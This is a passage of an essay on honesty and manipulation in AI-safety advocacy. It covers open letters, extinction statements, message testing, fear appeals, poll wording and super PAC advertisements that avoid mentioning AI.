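The letter is mainly a request, and people can sincerely request something they don't expect to get. The philosopher John Searle held that a request is sincere if the speaker wants the hearer to do what is asked. A union that demands a 10 percent pay rise while expecting 5 percent is sincere if it wants the 10. So signatories who wanted a pause but had no hope of one did nothing dishonest by signing.

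This defence doesn't cover people who didn't want a pause. Baeza-Yates thought a pause was the wrong thing to ask for. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said that he had neither expected nor hoped for one. He also told the students that he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He was discussing regulation and may have meant stopping permanently, but his remark is hard to reconcile with signing a demand to immediately stop training the largest models.

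The letter also contains claims, such as that companies are in an "out-of-control race". Making a claim sincerely requires believing it, and hardly anyone believes every sentence of a long document that someone else wrote. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told the students that signatories weigh up a text and sign if they agree with it on average. People vote for party manifestos in the same way. But by that standard, someone could sign a letter while rejecting its central demand if they agreed with enough of the rest.

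It would be fairer to treat a signature as vouching for the main demand and the main reason for it, unless the signatory publicly says otherwise. Rosman and Koppel could then sign honestly, but Baeza-Yates could not. Vardi is harder to place because the letter's statement that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" is close to what he valued in it, but that statement supports public control of AI and does not by itself require a six-month pause. The anonymous signatory could not vouch for much without reading the letter to the end.

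This standard also fits what readers are likely to infer. Few of them can judge the technical case, so they take each professor's name as a sign that someone who can judge it wants a pause. Struckman and Kupiec think the letter became famous because the expert signatures made it credible. If some experts signed only to draw attention to the subject, readers will overestimate how many favoured a pause.

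Signatories can prevent this by stating their reservations. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that the letter wasn't perfect but had the right spirit. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, wrote on Twitter that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Vardi and Baeza-Yates were also open about their reservations, letting the students quote them by name, though far fewer people will have read a course paper than the letter.

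Organisers could help too. The institute conceded that not all its signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", but this understates the disagreement of one man who signed and disagreed with almost every line. It could have let people attach a sentence to their names, or listed those who wanted the pause separately from those who shared only the general concern. It could also close old letters. Its page still invites people to sign, although companies went far beyond GPT-4 long ago, and it is unclear what someone who signs now is asking them to do.

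The letter also used the reputations of people who hadn't signed it, by citing their research. It opens by claiming that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks", and one of the papers it cites for this is about the harms of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote that paper, objected that those harms had never been about AI being too powerful. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, said that AI needn't reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as nuclear war.

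The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing someone claims only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This rule is reasonable, but the letter seems to have broken it, because Bender objected to the sentence that cited her. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by the letter.

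### The one-sentence statement

Two months later Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, tried to avoid these difficulties by asking signatories to agree to very little. They agreed, in 22 words, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was published. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

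Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of thirty measures would have diluted the message. The organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and what to do. He also wanted to correct the impression that only "a handful of doomers" were worried, when many people in the field were privately voicing the same concerns. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives similar aims. It says that experts find it hard to raise the most severe risks, and that the statement should make it common knowledge how many of them take these risks seriously.

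For that purpose, a list of names under one short sentence is good evidence, but it is poor evidence of almost anything else, because the sentence leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it, and what anyone should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people make a desperate effort to prevent it. He told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the statement "sounds true" both to people like him and to people who think the problem is more or less under control. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed as honestly as he did.

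The statement does presuppose that AI poses some risk of extinction, since it calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI". The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then explained that he didn't think AI posed such a risk. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he says he had understood the statement to put AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and was surprised by the headlines about extinction. His reading has some basis, since a pandemic or nuclear war could kill vast numbers of people without ending the species, but it doesn't fit the statement's wording. Schneier was probably sincere but read too quickly, and he publicly corrected the record within days, as a signatory in that position should.

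Like newspapers, the Center for AI Safety strengthened the message. It headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had said only that the two belong together as priorities. Someone might give equal priority to a less likely danger because governments have neglected it, so the headline attributes to the signatories a comparison they hadn't made. The release also says that their coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, which signatures cannot do. An organiser who collects names for a carefully worded sentence should describe it to journalists with the same care.

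A professor of AI argued in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to cause alarm, and that the organisers should have been more specific. If they had explained how extinction could happen, they would probably have lost signatories, who disagreed about that. But they could have kept the sentence and asked each signatory for a rough probability, then published the answers beside the names or as an anonymous summary. Readers would then have seen the disagreement as well as the concern. Without such figures, campaigners who show the statement to legislators, as ControlAI does, need to explain what it leaves out.

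The statement commits company heads to more than it does an outside scientist, because they can act on it directly. Someone who says the world should treat a danger as a priority, and then makes it worse without good reason, can be accused of hypocrisy. But the statement is easy to sign sincerely and almost impossible to break, because it names no measure. Altman could oppose any particular safety law and say that he prefers another way of reducing the risk.

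### Arguing from other people's premises

Advocates also make arguments that start from beliefs they don't share. An atheist safety campaigner may want to show a bishop that his church's teaching on human dignity counts against building superintelligence. Using religious language as though she were a believer would be insincere, for the same reason that the politician Jones was insincere when he quoted Scripture to win votes. She could instead say, "I don't share your faith, but I think it gives you a reason to support this bill."

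In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls described "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker argues from what she takes to be other people's basic religious or moral doctrines and tries to show them that they can accept a reasonable political view they had thought those doctrines ruled out. Rawls said that conjecture must be sincere and not manipulative, and that speakers should explain their intentions and say that they are not asserting the premises. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman defended the practice in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012). He also requires speakers to be open about not sharing the premises and to believe that the argument works for someone who does.

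Under these conditions the campaigner is sincere because she claims only that people who hold the bishop's beliefs have a reason to support the bill, and she must believe that claim. If she had to distort the church's teaching to reach her conclusion, the argument would be dishonest even if she admitted she was an atheist. She should also expect the bishop to correct her, since he knows his tradition better than she does. Rawls had basic political principles in mind, but the same conditions work for a bill on AI.

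The super PACs on both sides of the midterms did something that looks similar but was much less open. Koltai describes two advertisements paid for with money from Leading the Future. One praised a Democratic candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and the other praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The opposing network, around Public First Action, also supported or criticised Donald Trump in its advertisements depending on each candidate's voters.

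Each description may be true of the candidate, who may be proud of it. But the network can't think that resisting Trump's movement and fighting for it are both good reasons to send someone to Congress. If the network were reasoning from conjecture, it would have to say something in its advertisement like "we have no view on MAGA, but if you oppose it, this candidate does too, and we support him because of his position on AI." Nobody would pay to broadcast that, which suggests that these advertisements depend on viewers not knowing why the sponsor wants the candidate to win.

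### The deepfakes campaign

A different problem arises when advocates believe their premises but care more about something else. Before ControlAI concentrated on superintelligence, it campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Its campaign page warned that anyone with internet access could make one from a single photo or a ten-second voice clip, and that people used them for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse material.

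In February 2026, after Gabriel Alfour had criticised other groups for avoiding the subject of extinction, a critic brought up this campaign. He called it misleading, saying it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, used statistics selectively and relied on mood instead of argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith. He said he would be surprised if its staff really thought deepfakes were so terrible, and he suspected that they mainly wanted to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no danger of extinction, regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would clearly not be worthwhile.

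Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said that the page did give arguments, in language meant for the general public, and that a separate report gave more detail. He noted that most people find it abhorrent to make pornography of someone without consent. He then asked how serious the critic thought ControlAI believed deepfakes to be, and how serious its campaign had made them look. He argued that if there was no large gap between the two, the critic had no reason to call the campaign misleading.

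Alfour's question is a good test of sincerity because it compares the message with the speaker's own beliefs. A campaign can fail the test without saying anything false if it makes a harm look ten times worse than its staff think it is. But the critic would have had to guess what the staff believed, and he didn't say which passages exaggerated the harm or by how much. He had also asserted his claim about the costs of regulation without arguing for it, and Alfour invited him to do so. The dispute does not show that ControlAI disbelieved what it said about deepfakes.

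The test doesn't settle the complaint about purpose. People can sincerely think deepfakes are a serious harm and still campaign on them mainly because they hope to restrain AI in general. Deepfakes would then be a proxy issue, a lesser or different harm that an advocate campaigns on to reach an unstated aim. Alfour has said ControlAI began with short campaigns on various subjects partly to start its fundraising. This suggests mixed motives, but it doesn't show that ControlAI hid its larger aim. He says the group was also talking about extinction at the time.

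Like the union leader, a supporter who cared only about deepfakes would have wanted to know whether ControlAI would have proposed the same rules if superintelligence were impossible, and whether it would keep working on deepfakes once it had money for something else. ControlAI has since moved on from deepfakes. A sentence on the campaign page about its larger concern would have answered most of the complaint about bad faith, and the campaign would probably have lost few signatures from people who already wanted action on deepfakes.

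### Warnings that help the people who give them

Company leaders face a similar suspicion whenever they warn about AI. Many critics call such warnings "hype", which can mean that they are exaggerated or that they are insincere. Bender said that the pause letter was "dripping with" hype, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that it exaggerated what AI could do. Both thought the exaggeration distracted people from present harms, and Narayanan feared that it would lead companies to lock down their models and make security problems harder to fix. Their complaint was mainly about accuracy, and it could be right even if every signatory was sincere. The institute replied that more general AI might be possible sooner than many people had expected, and admitted that it could be wrong.

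The other charge is that companies exaggerate the danger because it helps them. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which can attract investors, and strict rules can keep new competitors out. The pause letter drew similar suspicion because Elon Musk signed it, and some people suspected he wanted to slow his competitors down. Tegmark called the idea "hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, which addresses the suspicion about the drafting but doesn't explain why Musk signed.

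In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a business gets rules written to suit itself. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI. Amodei replied that the law spared smaller firms. Most of its duties do fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be a poor way to hold back start-ups.

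Altman's 2023 proposal fits the critics' theory better. He supported requiring companies to get a government licence to make the most advanced models, and established companies can usually get a licence more easily than newcomers. But someone who truly feared these models would also have reason to want their makers licensed, so the proposal doesn't show that he was insincere. To show that, the critics need evidence of what he believed, not only of what he stood to gain.

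Some evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from people with little reason to flatter the companies. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Yet he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. He knew his colleagues' views better than those of his chief executives, but he would have been a likely person to expose the warnings if they were only a marketing trick. Vice President Vance, however, said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like a Trojan horse.

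That month, company leaders also took up the language of "Pacing the Frontier", the letter in which their employees had asked for the means to slow AI down. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported him. According to *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026), Altman took this to mean that progress would still be rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Before starting a major training run, OpenAI now writes an explicit argument that the run is safe, and Altman accepted that such precautions are expensive.

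Altman's explanation is more useful than a bare endorsement because he describes something OpenAI does and admits a downside. But outsiders can't check whether a company is moving more slowly than it could, since they don't know how fast it could move. They could check how long a run waited for its safety argument, or whether the company ever cancelled a run because the argument failed. Publishing those facts would make Altman more believable than repeating the endorsement would.

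The hardest case involves OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In autumn 2026 he and five other technology executives signed a voluntary White House agreement on behalf of their companies, promising to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from hacking into other systems. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", was at the same time using money from donors such as Brockman and his wife to influence at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

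Brockman's signature and his donation don't contradict each other, since someone who prefers promises to laws might well sign a voluntary agreement and also fund candidates who oppose strict laws. His donation is harder to reconcile with his company's position, because OpenAI's executives have been calling for federal safety rules. OpenAI's distinction between his personal gifts and its own position matters to who is bound, because an officer can sign for a company without personally favouring what it promises. However, his beliefs are the same in both roles, so legislators who want to know whether OpenAI's president will support a safety law can reasonably consider his donations.

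The two positions can be reconciled if Brockman sincerely wants one federal law and opposes a separate law in every state. He wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. Some of the group's choices fit this, such as its support for Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who wants federal law to block state rules on AI. Other candidates it has funded promise only to oppose "heavy-handed" regulation, which leaves open what regulation they would accept.

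Anthropic's spending matches its public statements more closely, because it warns about AI and funds a group that wants safeguards. But this doesn't show that its warnings are accurate or that it has no commercial motive. Like OpenAI, it is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution could attract customers and investors even if strict rules would cut its profits. For both companies, the best evidence of sincerity would be support for a specific rule that goes against their own interests. Brockman could provide such evidence by naming a federal safety law he wants passed and asking the group he funded to support candidates who would vote for it.

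## Messages chosen for their effect

Campaigners who believe everything they say still have to decide how to say it, and most choose the words they expect to work. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict this creates in a 1989 interview with *Discover*. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and therefore media coverage, so they have to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

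Schneider's critics usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 Julian Simon, who offered environmentalists bets that human welfare would improve, also attributed to him words he had never said, that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the misquotation after the issue had gone to print, but Schneider complained that the quotation Simon now called correct was still out of context.

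Even the full quotation is a little uncomfortable, because hoping to be both honest and effective doesn't help a speaker who finds she can't be both. Part of the trouble is Schneider's demanding description of honesty. Nobody can fit every caveat into a thirty-second interview, so if honesty requires the whole truth, everyone who speaks briefly is dishonest. It makes more sense to judge a short message by what people believe after hearing it. A speaker can omit most of her doubts without misleading anyone if her listeners end up with roughly the right idea of the danger and of how sure she is about it.

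Schneider's remedies fit this standard. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a range of writings from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. MIRI's plan for a short book with a detailed online reference is similar. Schneider also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to tell audiences that what to do about a danger is a choice about values. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are largely subjective, so a campaigner who quotes one should make clear that it is someone's judgement.

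### From clearer wording to a different subject

Suppose a campaigner drafts a message saying that the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey assigned a 10 percent probability to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. That wording will hold few people's attention.

A writer could make the survey result clearer by saying that about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of AI killing us all, or leaving us permanently powerless, at 10 percent or more. But if she then cut the part about powerlessness, readers would think the 10 percent referred to extinction alone.

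She could also frame the risk by opening with the one in ten chance of catastrophe instead of the nine in ten chance of avoiding it. This does little harm in a public debate, because her opponents can put the other figure first. Framing is more dangerous when the audience hears only one speaker, as the patient did when her doctor told her only how many people the treatment failed to save.

Selective evidence can mislead people even when every figure is accurate. Someone warning about AI risk might quote the survey's mean estimate of 18.3 percent and one OpenAI employee's estimate of 70 percent, but leave out the expert panel's median estimate of 2 percent if AI progress is slow. Although the questions differed, a reader who took the high figures as typical would be wrong about what experts think. An investor who quoted only the 2 percent would mislead people just as much.

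Finally, she could drop the survey and write about layoffs, as the managing group does. Adding the missing figures would fix selective evidence, but it wouldn't help here, because the leaflet leaves out her aim.

### What a message test rewards

Campaigns often choose their wording by experiment. They write several versions of a message, show each to a randomly chosen group of people, show another group nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between their answers is probably due to the messages.

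A message test finds the message that does best on whatever the campaign measured, which might be support for a bill, clicks or donations. Accuracy doesn't affect the score unless someone measures it. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a safety group tests three messages supporting the bill to restrict the largest AI models, with a thousand people in each group. It also asks participants what the median researcher in the survey said.

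| Message | Support for the bill | Know that the median was about 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 8% |
| "Half the AI researchers who answered a survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent human powerlessness. Most of those invited did not reply." | 54% | 71% |
| "Many AI researchers see a serious chance that AI will end in catastrophe." | 57% | 24% |
| "AI researchers expect AI to wipe us out in our children's lifetime." | 63% | 3% |

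The last message wins by far the most support, but it is false. If the group had asked only about support, it would not have known that the message misled nearly everyone.

When people write dozens of drafts, some will contain small exaggerations, and testing favors the ones that make a message more effective. After several rounds, the campaign's claims could go far beyond the evidence even if nobody in the group meant to deceive anyone. The group can prevent this by checking every draft for accuracy before testing it. If it would publish the most effective draft whether or not it was true, then on Klenk's account it is also manipulating people.

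The message about "a serious chance" is harder to judge. It is true, but readers have to guess the number, and most guess wrongly. The group could reasonably use it as a headline above an article that gives the number, but on a billboard without the number, the group would be relying on people's guesses.

### The advice to talk about jobs and children

Message tests have led some safety advocates to recommend talking less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to mobilise the public with concerns closer to people's daily lives. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which ran the earlier study of the public's worries about AI.

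An October 2025 survey tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last.

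This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether even the best one would get anybody to sign a petition. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

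Even if the ranking is right, a campaign that follows the advice could be framing its message fairly or concealing its aim, depending on what it asks for. Job losses and harm to children are real concerns, and a group that campaigns for rules on chatbots and children because it wants those rules is hiding nothing. The advice is only not to lead with extinction, so the group can still discuss it elsewhere. But Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general, and extinction is among the risks they start from. If a campaign gathered signatures from worried parents and presented them to legislators as support for limits on training the largest models, it would be using those parents much as the managing group uses the union leader. Critics suspected ControlAI's deepfakes campaign of something similar.

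The paper is public and frank about its strategy, to its writers' credit, but parents who see an advertisement about chatbots are unlikely to have read it.

The paper's advice on vivid stories is harder to defend. It explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so the suicide of Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot, leads people to believe such deaths are "more common than it may be in reality". It then recommends using this tendency, saying that vivid stories of present harm help to raise the issue "regardless of how common they may be". The paper thus identifies a mistake that people are likely to make and advises campaigners to benefit from it. A single death can be a good reason for a safety rule, and campaigners may certainly tell people about it, but they could add in one sentence that nobody knows how often such deaths happen.

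### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics complain that people who lead their warnings with extinction distract from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

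People who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms, which participants in general thought more likely than existential ones. One result suggesting distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was much smaller, was in the opposite direction, and could easily have been chance.

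This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about biased or deceptive AI. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate ten dangers as serious, while a legislature with time for one hearing has to choose among them. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

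Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of such claims, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the fear. That seems at least as plausible, although investment and fear could also have reinforced each other.

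### How easily warnings change minds

Other researchers have tested whether warnings about AI persuade people, and some of them hope that the warnings do. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to each read one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. They spent about three minutes on it, and 79 percent said it had made them more concerned.

Wilson's study can't establish his conclusion that public opinion is easy to influence. He asked people only afterwards how much the text they read had changed their minds, and many would have guessed what answer he hoped for. Twenty of them were his friends and family, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. The differences between the four texts' effects were small enough to be due to chance. A story about gradually losing control did best, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals did worst. If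 a larger study confirmed this pattern, campaigners would have a reason to prefer stories to explanations.

It is better to ask people for their views before and after they read something, as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) did. The study included a set of "Doomsday" articles to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

The organisers of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also surveyed the audience before and after it. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation, and questions and answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. They had chosen to attend, and 93 percent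 of them already thought the risk should be a global priority.

The change depended on how much people already knew. Among those with little knowledge, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. Perhaps the newcomers were learning good arguments that the experts already knew, or perhaps they were easier to sway in one evening. Asking them again a few months later, once they had read some critics, would help distinguish these explanations.

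### What fear does to an audience

Researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. The largest analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its position than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

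Some of that effect may not be due to fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues used a group that saw no message as the comparison whenever a study had one, so the frightened group had often also received more information. They could compare high fear directly with moderate fear in 21 samples and found no difference, though the estimate was imprecise. There is therefore little evidence that frightening people more would help a campaigner who has already made them moderately afraid.

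Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger. A separate analysis, *Threatening communication*, counted only the six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and found that threats worked only when people felt able to respond. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found no effect on tetanus vaccination rates.

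These results also bear on the advice to avoid mentioning extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message, citing terror management theory, which concerns how people cope with mortality. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of that theory's predictions and found no support for them. Messages that used the word "death" had a smaller average effect on the day people saw them than messages that didn't (0.16 against 0.34), and the margins of error barely overlapped. But the effect was still positive, and more than two weeks later the gap was smaller and well within the margins of error.

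It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. About four-fifths of the samples were about health, where the danger is usually personal and the remedy is something like a vaccination. One experiment from 1965 compared threats to the listener, his family and his nation. The threat to the family worked best, and the threat to the nation had almost no effect. That would fit the advice to talk about children, but each comparison involved fewer than thirty men.

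### When fear fits the danger

Even if frightening people works, it may not be fair. Fear is fitting when a danger is serious and likely enough to deserve it. Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Climate Change Activism* reports that when someone raised the worry that fear might stop people from acting on climate change, the environmentalist Bill McKibben replied that "reality is what it is, and we should describe it". That answer is good where the facts are well established. Where people disagree about the danger itself, as they do with AI, a speaker can at least state her own estimate faithfully and admit how uncertain it is.

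A campaigner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent has good reason to be afraid and to say so. But she inflates the fear if her film shows everyone dying and lets viewers think she expects this, when she thinks it probably won't happen. Adding detail can also inflate fear. A story in which an AI escapes from a particular laboratory and kills people with swarms of tiny machines is easier to picture than "we might lose control", but it is less likely, because each added detail also has to come true.

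Since people respond better when they feel able to help, campaigners are also tempted to exaggerate how much a remedy would achieve. "Sign this petition to save your children" promises far more than a petition can do. Opponents of regulation face the same temptations when they warn that China will overtake the United States. They should be able to say how likely they think that is and how much a particular safety law would add to the risk.

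*Nature*'s editorial dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replies that in risk management, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good reason to discuss even a 1 percent chance of extinction, but not to let people think the chance is 50 percent.

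### Polls that find the wanted answer

Campaigns test messages partly to change opinion, but they can also use a poll's wording to make it seem that the public already agrees with them. In the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked how much people agreed or disagreed "that AI requires regulation". That is a reasonable starting point for an academic study that goes on to ask about details. But readers would learn very little from the headline "most people agree that AI requires regulation", because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, and the question doesn't mention any drawback or particular rule. The researchers had also just asked whether AI was a risk to society and how predictable its consequences were, which may have made people more cautious.

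Gallup's wording was more informative. According to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules that make AI safe and protect people's data, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". That wording includes a drawback, though some people wouldn't mind slower development. An industry group could ask whether Congress should replace fifty conflicting state laws with one clear national standard, and it might find a majority too. Each side could then tell legislators that the public supported it, and some people would be in both majorities.

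Poll results about extinction vary just as much. In a poll by Rethink Priorities, 22 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within fifty years. In a YouGov poll, 44 percent called extinction from AI "very" or "somewhat" likely. Wilson cites both, and also reports that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI. When a pollster asks about losing control of AI, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned, but when people rank problems unprompted, they put AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. A campaigner could claim that people care a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which result they cite.

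No single wording is neutral, so a group that commissions a poll should publish all the questions in order, including any it tried and dropped. It could also ask its opponents to write one of the questions. If respondents still support a rule when a question states the opponents' best objection, legislators have much better reason to believe that the support is real.

### Election advertisements that don't mention AI

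The groups that spent the most on AI policy in 2026 often did not mention AI in their campaign advertisements. Koltai and the investigative group Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. She found that Leading the Future ran advertisements both for and against Trump's movement, and that the rival network did the same in Texas. There, Defending Our Values promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy promoted the Democrat Colin Allred, with advertisements that took opposite positions on Trump. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

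Other messages were just as generic. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes two that were paid for with AI money. One recommended a Utah Republican because Trump had said she "will never let you down", and the other praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma".

Leading the Future's first advertisement, in December 2025, called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, a "Trump conservative". According to Gold, the advertisement didn't mention AI directly and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. In its announcement to the press the same day, Leading the Future (2025) said it was supporting candidates who would champion American leadership in AI and a national framework for regulating it. Voters who saw only the advertisement weren't told why the group wanted Gober elected.

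Voters are choosing a representative who will vote on hundreds of subjects, and a candidate's attitude to Trump matters more to most of them than his views on AI, as the networks could point out. A voter who wanted a Trump supporter and got one has no complaint about the candidate. But the sponsors chose him for his position on AI, which voters might have disliked. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises" the building of data centres. Leaving AI out of an advertisement avoids reminding people of that hostility.

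### Comparing what different audiences hear

Outsiders can test a group's consistency by collecting everything it tells its different audiences. The group fails if any audience would discover, from reading what the others were told, that the group had misled it about the facts or about what the group wants. This takes less imagination than the publicity test, in which people imagine that a method became known, because the messages already exist. Koltai could compare the advertisements because Google keeps a public archive of political advertising.

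The test allows a group to change its emphasis. The open group can talk to a union about jobs and to parents about chatbots, and either audience could find the same bill, reasons and long-term aim in the other's leaflet. The managing group fails because the union leader would learn from the defence committee's briefing that the jobs provisions weren't the point. The two election networks also fail. A Democrat who credited Leading the Future with opposing Trump's movement would be surprised by what it told Republicans in Texas, and someone who saw both of the rival network's Texas advertisements would realise that its real reason was missing from both.

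The test has to cover all the messages funded by whoever decides how to spend the money, even if they come from separate legal entities. If it applied to each entity separately, any group could pass by setting up a new one for every audience. "Defending Our Values" and "Jobs and Democracy", for example, each back a single party, so each looks consistent by itself. The contradiction appears only when messages from the whole network are compared.

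The test can also be unfair to honest groups. If a group changes its mind between messages, or its staff disagree, the comparison will make it look deceptive. A group can deal with this by dating its statements and saying when its position has changed.

A group can pass this test and still be deceptive, by telling everyone the same false statistic or concealing its aim from everyone equally. The managing group could pass by sending the leaflet about layoffs to the whole country and never mentioning anything else. Passing therefore shows only that a group tells everyone the same story, though failing is still a good reason for suspicion.

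Finally, the test needs a record of what each audience heard. Anyone can look up an old advertisement, but there is usually no public record of what a campaigner told a legislator in a private meeting.

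## Private briefings and respect for the audience's reasoning

A speaker respects an audience's reasoning if people can afterwards check what she told them, hear the other side, take time to decide, and refuse. She can still be one-sided and charming. Even without a record of a private meeting, outsiders can ask whether it left the listener able to do these things. This definition is easier to apply than Klenk's account of manipulation because it depends on the listener's position, not on what the speaker secretly cared about.

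A minister can ask her department to check a claim by the next morning, but a backbencher with three staff probably can't. A speaker who wants to respect the backbencher's reasoning therefore has to give him more help, for example by bringing the sources and saying who disagrees.

### Seeking agreement and seeking results

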